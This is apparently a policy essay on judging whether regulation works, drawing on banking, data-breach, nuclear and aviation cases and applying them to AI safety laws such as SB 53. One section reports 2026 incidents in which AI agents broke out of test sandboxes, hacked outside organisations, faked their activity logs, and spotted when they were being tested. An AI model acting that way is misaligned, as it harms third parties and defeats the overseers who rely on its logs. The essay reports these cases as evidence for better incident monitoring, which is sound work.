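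Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the banks' estimates with what borrowers went on to do. They could do this because supervisors approved the models gradually, one portfolio at a time. For several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others whose requirement did not, although it reported estimates for both. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were:

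| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimated chance of default | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not affect it | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks were too optimistic about the loans on which optimism saved them capital, and slightly too pessimistic about the rest.

The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so the researchers compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two or more of these banks at once. Each company's banks were all supposed to estimate the same thing, its chance of defaulting in the next year. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than estimates that did not. The bias was stronger at banks with less capital to spare.

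The errors were proportionally largest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. A €100 loan without collateral required €1.90 of capital based on the bank's own estimates and would have required €6.10 based on actual defaults. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion across all the loans with approved models, or 76 per cent more than the rules required for the unsecured part of those loans.

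The supervisors' files would have looked reassuring, because each model had passed an examination and the approved models were somewhat better than the others at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones. But their estimates were too low overall, which is hard to see when checking one model at a time. In a portfolio of 500 loans with the average figures in the table, the bank would predict nine defaults and 13 would occur. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Across the study's roughly 238,000 yearly loan records, the same error amounts to almost 2,000 unpredicted defaults.

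Banks also did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. Supervisors might have noticed if they had. The bias was mostly in estimates for new loans. Banks underestimated more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010.

Behn and colleagues think the banks knew that these loans were riskier, because the banks charged higher interest on them. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, and the researchers could infer them from repayments and company accounts for only a small part of the sample. The researchers also discuss a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan, so it ends up with many loans whose risk it has underestimated.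 The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they could not establish whether the supervisors were naive or captured by the industry.

OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went wrong because nobody updated the model. In Germany, banks had a financial reason to prefer low estimates of default risk, and annual validation did not correct them. The German study is relevant to safety frameworks under which an AI company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold that is expensive to cross. But it does not prove that AI companies understate their risks. Loans default often enough for an outsider to check a bank's predictions against outcomes, and nobody has yet been able to do the same for an AI company's predictions about biological weapons.

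The study also did not measure whether the regime achieved its final aim, a more stable banking system. The researchers measured how much capital was missing, but not whether more banks failed as a result. They did not try to weigh the missing capital against possible benefits, such as the extra lending by the banks that used their own models.

### Data breach laws

The closest precedent for AI transparency laws is probably the laws that require companies to tell people when they have lost those people's personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had passed one. Legislators hoped that people who received a notice would protect themselves, for instance by closing accounts or freezing their credit reports, and that companies would improve their security to avoid sending one. Both responses should reduce identity theft.

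In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when states passed these laws to estimate their effect. They grouped monthly counts of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission into half-years from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. Their method extends difference-in-differences to handle many states and starting dates.

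An early draft of the paper found no statistically significant effect, as iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported at the time. A later preprint put the average reduction at 5.7 per cent, and the published estimate was 6.1 per cent, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). The early draft necessarily covered fewer years, so the change is not suspicious in itself, but a result that appears only in later versions needs more support than one present from the start.

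The size of the effect is also unclear. In the preprint, Romanosky and colleagues describe it in one place as a fall in identity theft and in another as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches. They also say that breaches caused up to 30 per cent of the thefts with a known cause. If a law reduced all identity theft by 6 per cent by preventing only breach-related thefts, it must have prevented about a fifth of them, which would be a large effect for a requirement to send letters. If only breach-related theft fell by 6 per cent, the fall in all identity theft would be less than 2 per cent.

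The method could miss part of the benefit. The laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so an Oregon shop with customers in California had a reason to improve its security before Oregon had a law. Its Oregon customers would have benefited too, which would narrow the difference between the two states. People who receive a notice may also be more likely to complain to the commission if their identity is stolen. But states that passed laws early may have been taking other measures against identity theft at the same time, and the estimated benefit would include the effects of those measures.

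A state official who counted breach notices would have learned almost nothing about identity theft. Companies had little reason to report breaches until the laws required it, so the number of known breaches rose as the laws spread. That rise was consistent both with security getting worse and with the law working. California's first counts of AI incidents under SB 53 will have the same problem.

Later researchers have not settled the question. Kesari (2024) writes that all 50 states had adopted such a law by 2018, but that scholars are pessimistic about whether the laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls their effectiveness "far from settled". Every state therefore has a law whose main intended benefit is still in doubt, and no state without one is left to serve as a comparison.

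### When can a regime's effect be measured?

These researchers could compare many similar cases: 473 factories, 818 employers, hundreds of thousands of loan records, and 50 states over 16 half-years. Some were subject to the rule while others were not, or not yet. The harm was also common. California's dangerous workplaces have injuries every year, and about one in 40 of the German loans defaulted.

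A rough calculation shows why common harms are easier to study. Suppose that two groups of employers are the same size, that only one has inspections, and that the other has *N* injuries. Chance alone makes the difference between the two totals vary by about √(2*N*). If inspections prevent a fraction *d* of injuries, the difference will be about *d* × *N*, and it will stand out clearly only if it is at least twice the chance variation. That requires

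*N* ≥ 8 ÷ *d*²

Detecting the 9.4 per cent fall in California would take about 900 cases in the unregulated group. Detecting a halving of the harm would take about 32. These figures assume that injuries happen independently, but in practice they cluster at certain workplaces, so a real study needs more.

The researchers also had a measure of the result that came from outside the regime's own paperwork: re-checks in Gujarat, compensation claims in California and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. In Germany, the estimates came from the banks, but whether a borrower later defaulted did not depend on the bank's model.

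Hiring tools meet most of these conditions. Thousands of employers screen applicants, many of them with similar software, and each makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. If a tool rejects women unfairly, a large enough set of applications should show it. An inspector could also repeat a bias audit on the same records, much as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings. But New York City lacks the data, and it applied its law to every covered employer on the same day. The city could collect the data and introduce future rules in stages. Its ignorance about discrimination results from how it designed and ran the law, and other governments can avoid it.

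Measuring whether a regime works is much harder with only a few frontier developers. About a dozen companies have safety frameworks, and they differ in their models, customers and resources. SB 53 applied to all the large ones at once, and a developer that becomes more careful because of a California law will probably be more careful everywhere, as the Oregon shop was. The catastrophes that these regimes are meant to prevent are too rare for a comparison, which would need 32 cases. Most of the data about less serious failures belongs to the companies.

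The German study suggests a partial solution to the problem of having few companies to study. Only 45 banks used their own models, but the researchers compared individual loans instead of banks and counted defaults instead of bank failures. An evaluator with access to an AI developer's systems could similarly compare conversations with and without a particular filter, or count how often models evade monitoring before and after the safeguards change. Those events are frequent enough to measure, and the results would show whether a safeguard works against ordinary failures inside one company. The evaluator would still need separate evidence that fewer ordinary failures mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

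## What does the absence of disasters prove?

No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale that California's SB 53 defines. Officials who enforce a law meant to prevent such catastrophes can truthfully report every year that none has occurred. They would report the same thing if the law had prevented one, if the danger had always been small, or if the danger was serious and they had been lucky so far. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure what inspections achieve, but a few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a regime works.

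### What a quiet spell rules out

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula called the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If *n* patients have had the operation without a particular complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

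The formula comes from asking how high the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If the risk is *p* each time, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that gives such a record only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A regulator can count quarters instead of patients. After 20 quarters without a disaster, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent a quarter. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) does the same sum for a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The approximation works best with more than 30 cases, and the exact figure for 20 is 13.9 per cent. That limit is still high, equivalent to a 45 per cent chance of disaster each year.

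SB 53 had been in force for only three complete quarters by early December 2026. After three quarters without a disaster, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of one is 63 per cent a quarter, so the record so far rules out almost nothing.

Counting each company separately doesn't help. Twelve companies with five years each without a disaster make 60 company-years, which lowers the upper limit on the risk to 5 per cent per company per year. But if all 12 ran that risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year would be 46 per cent.

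The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. That is reasonable for a surgeon who repeats one operation, but AI developers keep releasing more capable models. Five years without a disaster with older models are therefore weaker evidence about the sixth year than the formula implies.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Twenty quiet quarters would be unsurprising whether the true risk were 5 per cent a quarter or one in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a limit chosen for caution may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. An official who tracked ten kinds of disaster, none of which had happened in 20 quarters, might add up ten limits of 15 per cent and get 150 per cent. The correct combined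 limit is still about 15 per cent, because none of the ten has happened.

### How much should a quiet spell change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a more direct answer, provided that the official states what she believed beforehand. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a regime works and that it does not. If it works, the risk of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, and if it does not, the risk is 3 per cent. Five years then pass without a disaster. The probability that the regime works is now

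(0.5 × 0.99⁵) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99⁵ + 0.5 × 0.97⁵) = 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.859) ≈ 0.525

Five years without a disaster have raised her confidence that the regime works from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The increase is small because such a record was very probable whether the regime worked or was useless. At this rate she would need about 144 years without a disaster to become 95 per cent sure. A disaster in the sixth year would cut her confidence to 27 per cent.

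Her starting belief therefore matters far more than the record. An official who started 90 per cent sure would be 91 per cent sure after the five years, and a critic who started 10 per cent sure would be 11 per cent sure, so both could honestly say that events were consistent with their original view.

Quiet years are stronger evidence that a regime works when the danger without it is high. If the yearly risk under a useless regime were 20 per cent, the same five years would raise the official's confidence from 50 to 74 per cent. People who expected an AI catastrophe almost immediately should therefore learn something from its absence. They still have to decide whether the regime prevented it or whether they had overrated the danger, and the calculation above leaves out the second possibility.

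### Learning from near misses

Near misses can provide evidence much faster because they are more common. Suppose that in any year the chance of a serious near miss is 40 per cent if the regime works and 80 per cent if it does not. One year without a near miss would raise the official's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. Reaching 75 per cent from the absence of disasters alone would take 54 years. But the official has to be sure that somebody would have noticed a near miss, and that near misses and disasters have the same causes.

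The US nuclear industry had a near miss in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the fault after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there did not know the lesson of Davis-Besse. They made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

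That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which turns near misses into estimates of risk. Its analysts read the reports that plants must file about equipment failures and other abnormal events. For an event that might be serious, they work as follows:

1. They take a model of the plant that sets out which combinations of failures would damage the core, with a probability for each failure.
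2. They mark whatever broke down in the event as failed.
3. They leave everything else at its normal failure rate and calculate the chance that enough of it would have failed as well.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The other generator fails one time in 20, and when it does, staff fail to restore power in time one time in 10. The chance of core damage, given the event, is 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 in 1,000. The commission treats anything above one in a million as a precursor and anything above one in 1,000 as a significant precursor. Adding up the probabilities for all precursors and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate.

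The programme's first report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which the industry considered far too high. US plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another severe accident, although even the lower figure implied six or seven. This is strong evidence that the rate is now below that estimate, but it cannot show whether the estimate was wrong from the start or the plants became safer after Three Mile Island.

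The method has also missed dangers. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, while the commission's inspectors regarded the plant as a good performer. Analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, but they could make that estimate only because someone had found the hole.

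Aviation depends more on people reporting their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA cautions that the number of reports does not measure how often such events happen, because reporting is voluntary.

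Even a good count of near misses can't show how often to expect a disaster unless we also know what share of near misses end in one. Accident investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times, or about 26 times a year. At that rate, there would be a collision about every 19 years if one encounter in 500 ended in one, and about every two years if one in 50 did. None of the 85 encounters ended in a collision, so the record was not enough to tell which share was closer to the truth.

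In January 2025 an army helicopter struck an airliner near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. The FAA had data on close encounters there but had not acted on it in time. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) reports a similar lesson from healthcare, where incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

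### The incidents of summer 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that some experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." The 1977 event at Davis-Besse is a closer parallel because the attack, though it harmed Hugging Face, was a near miss by the standard of SB 53, and other developers still had time to learn from it.

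Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. The search took two days, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and neither of the two victims that the company could reach at first had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic came across a fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four again, according to its later assessment (2026).

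The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own that July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. OFHEO made a similar mistake when it kept using a model of mortgage defaults that had fitted an older market.

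Two earlier incidents came to light in September:

| Incident | When it happened | Who uncovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August, while preparing transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic's models, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, in July, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers |
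| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, in September |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, within days |
| Agents in AISI's tests | July | AISI's security team, after three days |

No regulator uncovered any of these. The developers were also slow to notice what their own models had done. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). The RubyGems registry noticed trouble at the time, suspending new registrations for four days in May and removing more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. The public learned only four months later that OpenAI's agents had been on the site. OpenAI maintains that they used it only for harmless tasks.

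Incidents came to light within days when the victim had good security or the network had an alarm. Otherwise, they took months to discover, and usually somebody had to go looking. No incidents were reported in the months before July 2026, but at least four of them had already happened, so an official who took the lack of reports as a good sign would have been wrong.

### Did any law bring them out?

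Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use California's definition of a reportable incident. The two lawyers criticise the definition because a company has to report only if it knows that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased. Often only an investigation could establish those facts, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

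The case for deception has since become stronger. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. But a prosecutor would have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU Act probably did better. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. It is less clear whether the companies were required to report. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates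 AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

A duty this uncertain leaves companies a lot of discretion. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. Both could be right if OpenAI filed late.

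The Commission has since used its powers to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the voluntary accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded details about their security and monitoring. These requests may be the Act's most useful contribution so far, because they also reach companies that have disclosed nothing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that silence from other developers does not mean they had no incidents. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot have since joined the list.

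AISI's findings did not depend on a legal duty either. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A company could therefore end that source of evidence by withdrawing its consent.

### From an AI near miss to an estimate of risk

A nuclear analyst would ask what else had to go wrong for one of these incidents to become a catastrophe. In AISI's worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and a human reviewer refused it, so part of the answer is that the reviewer would have had to accept the code. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. But nobody knows how often reviewers let such code through, or how often the result would be a disaster. The nuclear commission has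 decades of records on how often valves and generators fail. Without similar data, analysts can rank AI incidents by how many safeguards were left, but any estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would be close to a guess.

The rate of incidents also depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Agents went out of bounds in 8 per cent of AISI's runs. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 per cent, so AISI's rate was almost 2,000 times as high. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs it had misconfigured the task. It also included unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted actual break-ins. A regulator can't infer from either rate how ordinary products behave. Test results may also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly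 distinguish tests from real use, and models may behave differently when they do.

The incidents are evidence about how well the current regimes detect failures, but they do not show whether the laws have made a catastrophe more or less likely. Developers and a government institute failed to contain their agents and often took months to find out, and state reporting laws did not require them to tell anyone.

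### More harm or better reporting?

Officials will probably see more AI incidents reported in 2027 than in 2026. Like the rise in data breach notices, the increase could mean either more harm or better reporting. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose reports rise from 10 to 30. Actual incidents may have tripled from 20 to 60, with half reported in both years. Or they may have fallen from 100 to 40 while the share that companies detected and reported rose from 10 to 75 per cent. In the second case the regime would be doing well, although critics could cite the threefold increase in reports as evidence against it.

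Some of the rise in incident counts in 2026 clearly came from searching for incidents. Anthropic's count went from zero to four between July and August, and all four incidents were already in its records. OpenAI has announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, so its count may rise even if its agents behave no worse.

There is also evidence of a real change. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people without specific prompting, although it says the permissive conditions of its tests had been common practice. More capable agents can do more with an open connection. Developers also run far more of them, so incidents would increase even if the rate per run stayed constant.

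How officials respond to disclosures will affect later counts. If they treat each one as a failure, companies will have a reason to search less. Arnold and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, a company that comes forward gets more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Aviation dealt with this by protecting pilots who report themselves, though a developer that knew of a danger and ignored it has a much weaker claim to protection.

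Evaluators can separate the two readings by dating each incident by when it happened instead of when someone found it, dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs, and searching old and new records with the same method. AISI is already auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds none in tests of older models with equally open internet access, the models have probably changed, but if it finds many, the earlier lack of reports came from a lack of monitoring.

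## How can outcome tracking expose a failing regime?

Outcome tracking means continuing to measure the harm that a regime should reduce, instead of counting compliance. It can expose a failing regime only if officials set it up so that failure would show. They need to take five steps, in this order:

1. Write down how the rule should reduce the harm.
2. Record a baseline before the rule starts.
3. State in advance what result would count as failure.
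4. Measure the outcome through a channel that the regulated companies do not control.
5. Give the evaluation to someone else.

### Before the rule starts

A city council might expect a bias-audit rule to work like this: an auditor finds that a tool passes too few women, the employer asks the vendor to fix it, the tool passes more women, and managers hire more of them. Officials can measure each step and, if the number of women hired does not change, find where the process stopped. With the retuned software that raised its audit ratio to 1, every measurement except the number of women hired would have improved.

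People who design AI rules often leave this step out. Bogen (2025) writes in *Assessing AI* that nearly all stated goals of AI audits and assessments assume the work will somehow lead organisations to reduce the risks it uncovers, but that assumptions about how this will happen differ dramatically.

A baseline has to use the same measure as the later figures, collected in the same way. New York City would now have to reconstruct one from whatever records employers kept from before July 2023. The EU AI Act's delayed duties for hiring software start only in December 2027, as Dussert notes in *Who judges the judges?* (2026), so national authorities could still build a baseline by recording whom employers hire over the coming year. The amended Act's new Article 4a also allows, under narrow conditions, the use of sensitive data such as people's race to detect or correct bias, according to *From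 Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

Comparing results only with a historical baseline can mislead. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped Colorado officials establish the facts of benefit claims. The officials liked the tool, and results improved on the historical baseline, but officials with the tool were no faster than a control group without it. Without the control group, the state might have credited the tool with a gain in speed it did not produce.

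To define failure, officials have to choose the smallest effect that would make a rule worthwhile. Suppose a city decides to keep its audit rule only if the rule raises the ratio of women's to men's hiring rates by at least 0.05. An evaluator estimates a gain of 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.04. The whole range is below 0.05, so the rule has failed by the city's own standard. If the range ran from −0.06 to 0.08, the study would be too imprecise to show whether the rule had met that standard, and the city would need more data.

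Officials who set a standard after seeing the results can always choose one they meet, and they can also loosen a target they have already published. Ho and colleagues report that the US Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218. Its goal for 2025 was 215 days. The new goal may have been a realistic correction, but an agency that meets it will still be about 50 days slower than its 2023 target.

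### Channels that companies do not control

Random inspection is the simplest independent channel. Suppose an agency draws 200 of a city's employers at random, demands their records and finds that 30 of them use a covered tool without an audit. The violation rate among all the city's employers is probably between 10 and 20 per cent. Complaints can't provide that figure, however many come in. The agency should also keep the list from which it drew the 200, because researchers studying California's workplace inspections had no such list to work with. Sampling companies makes little sense when there are only a dozen AI developers, but an inspector could pick random days from a developer's logs and check whether its safety filters were running.

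Test complaints measure how well a reporting channel works. If only a known share of test calls arrives, officials can correct the number of real ones:

complaints made ≈ complaints received ÷ share of test calls that arrive

New York State auditors found that a quarter of their 12 test calls reached the right department. If both of the complaints the city received in two years came by phone, people probably made about eight. With so few test calls, the true number could be anywhere from about four to 40. Even 40 would be very few for a city of New York's size, so lost calls alone do not explain the low number of complaints. Cal OES could likewise file test incident reports and time how long they take to reach someone who understands them.

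Researchers can measure discrimination, which neither method does, by sending employers pairs of made-up applications that differ only in, say, a name that suggests the applicant's race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the largest such study, in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The economists found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of the positions. A city could run a test like this before and after its audit rule starts. An employer that had bought a clean audit and changed nothing else would get the same result both times.

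Test applications only show whether an employer calls back, not whom it hires or whether software made the decision. They also don't work on some software. The vendor pymetrics asked applicants to play up to 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and an invented applicant has no natural way to play. But unlike human recruiters, hiring software gives the same answer every time it gets the same data. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. A regulator could similarly run one set of real applicants through the versions of a tool from before and after an audit.

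The same study shows the value of an independent re-check. The vendor's own researchers had found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Across all its clients, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues got similar overall figures but also examined each job separately. In 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants at less than 0.8 times the rate for white applicants, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

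Such gaps can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. It recommends 130 of 200 from each group, so the overall ratio is 1, although the ratio within each kind of job is 0.63. New York City's guidance does not specify which figure an auditor should use. About 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race, so the study probably missed some affected jobs. It also covers only the software's recommendations, not the employers' final choices.

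Bommasani and colleagues could publish these results because their contract gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. Evaluators often can't get such terms. Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). A legislature that wants an outside evaluation therefore has to write the evaluator's access into the rule. Bogen considers an inquiry highly independent only if nobody constrains what the evaluators examine or how they describe their findings.

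### Laws that start at different times

When states adopt similar laws in different years, evaluators can use difference-in-differences, with later adopters as the comparison group for earlier ones. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) applies an extended version of this method to laws passed by 26 US states between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI-generated election material or require a label on it. The researchers ran detection software on website text, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates to estimate how much of each campaign's material came from AI. They then tested whether candidates used less AI-generated material once their state's law was in force, compared with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates in other states in the same year.

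Overall, they detected no difference. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI material under such a law, but candidates for state and local office did not. One significant result among several comparisons could easily be due to chance, and Gueorguieva and colleagues say their findings are not evidence that the laws changed behaviour. In another model, which also drew on lasting differences between states, candidates under a prohibition used about 15 per cent more AI material. Perhaps the states where campaigns already used a lot of AI were quicker to legislate. An official who looked only at that model could have concluded that the laws backfired.

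None of 505 randomly chosen posts with an image that the software had flagged as AI-generated carried a disclosure, and the researchers found only one disclosure on all the campaign websites. A regulator that relied on disclosures instead of an independent measurement would have thought that campaigns hardly used AI. The software also makes mistakes. On a set of 340 images that earlier researchers had labelled, its results matched the labels 78 per cent of the time. Such errors make a comparison between states less precise, but they need not bias it if they are equally common in every state.

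This does not show that the laws failed. They mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, and usually only in the last one to four months before an election, whereas the researchers measured all AI content. A law could have stopped every fake video of an opponent without changing that total. The states also had not said what reduction they expected, so nobody can tell whether a small effect would count as success.

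Researchers can also use staggered dates to learn which version of a law works. The legal scholar Aniket Kesari studied states' data breach laws with a related method that compares each state with a weighted mix of others. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies to tell customers about a breach had only a small effect, but requiring them to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. If that result is right, earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they averaged strong and weak laws together.

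Hiring tools suit this method fairly well, since most employers recruit locally and a city can choose when audits start. The city could draw lots so that half of its large employers start audits in January and the other half a year later. The main difficulty is that employers share vendors. More than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used the vendor HireVue in 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues. If a vendor fixes its software for all its customers because half of them need an audit, hiring improves in both groups and the estimated effect is too small. The city could avoid this by giving all of a vendor's customers the same start date, but it would then be comparing a handful of vendors instead of thousands of employers.

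The comparison fails for frontier models because developers usually offer the same models in every state. Suppose SB 53 makes developers more careful, and serious incidents in California fall from 20 to 10. If they change the model for everyone, incidents also fall from 20 to 10 in a state without such a law. The difference between the two changes is zero, so the law appears to have had no effect even though it halved the number of incidents. Adding New York and Illinois to the study would not help, because their laws cover the same companies.

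### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Without a comparison group, officials can at least estimate how many incidents they are missing. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that AI companies report 40 incidents in a year. An independent source, such as a team of researchers, finds 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The companies therefore reported 12 of the 30 that the researchers found, or 40 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40 per cent of the total, which must be about 100:

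total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 on neither list. Because only 12 incidents are on both, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

Repeating the estimate helps to show whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or better reporting. Suppose companies report 60 incidents the next year and the researchers again find 30, of which 24 are also in the companies' reports. The estimated total is then 75, so incidents have probably fallen even though reports have risen by half.

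*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the method. An incident's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other. Evaluators must be able to match incidents across the two lists correctly. Every incident must have the same chance of getting onto a given list, and the set of incidents must not change during the count.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the researchers learn of incidents from company announcements, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. An overlap of 20 incidents instead of 12, for example, gives an estimate of 60. If the researchers look mainly for incidents that companies have kept quiet about, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of six gives an estimate of 200.

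Lists can become dependent without anyone intending it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, points out that once the police and labour inspectors know of a death, the doctor who certifies it has probably heard that it was work-related. It also quotes a warning that, with only two lists, nobody can directly test the assumption that they are independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources.

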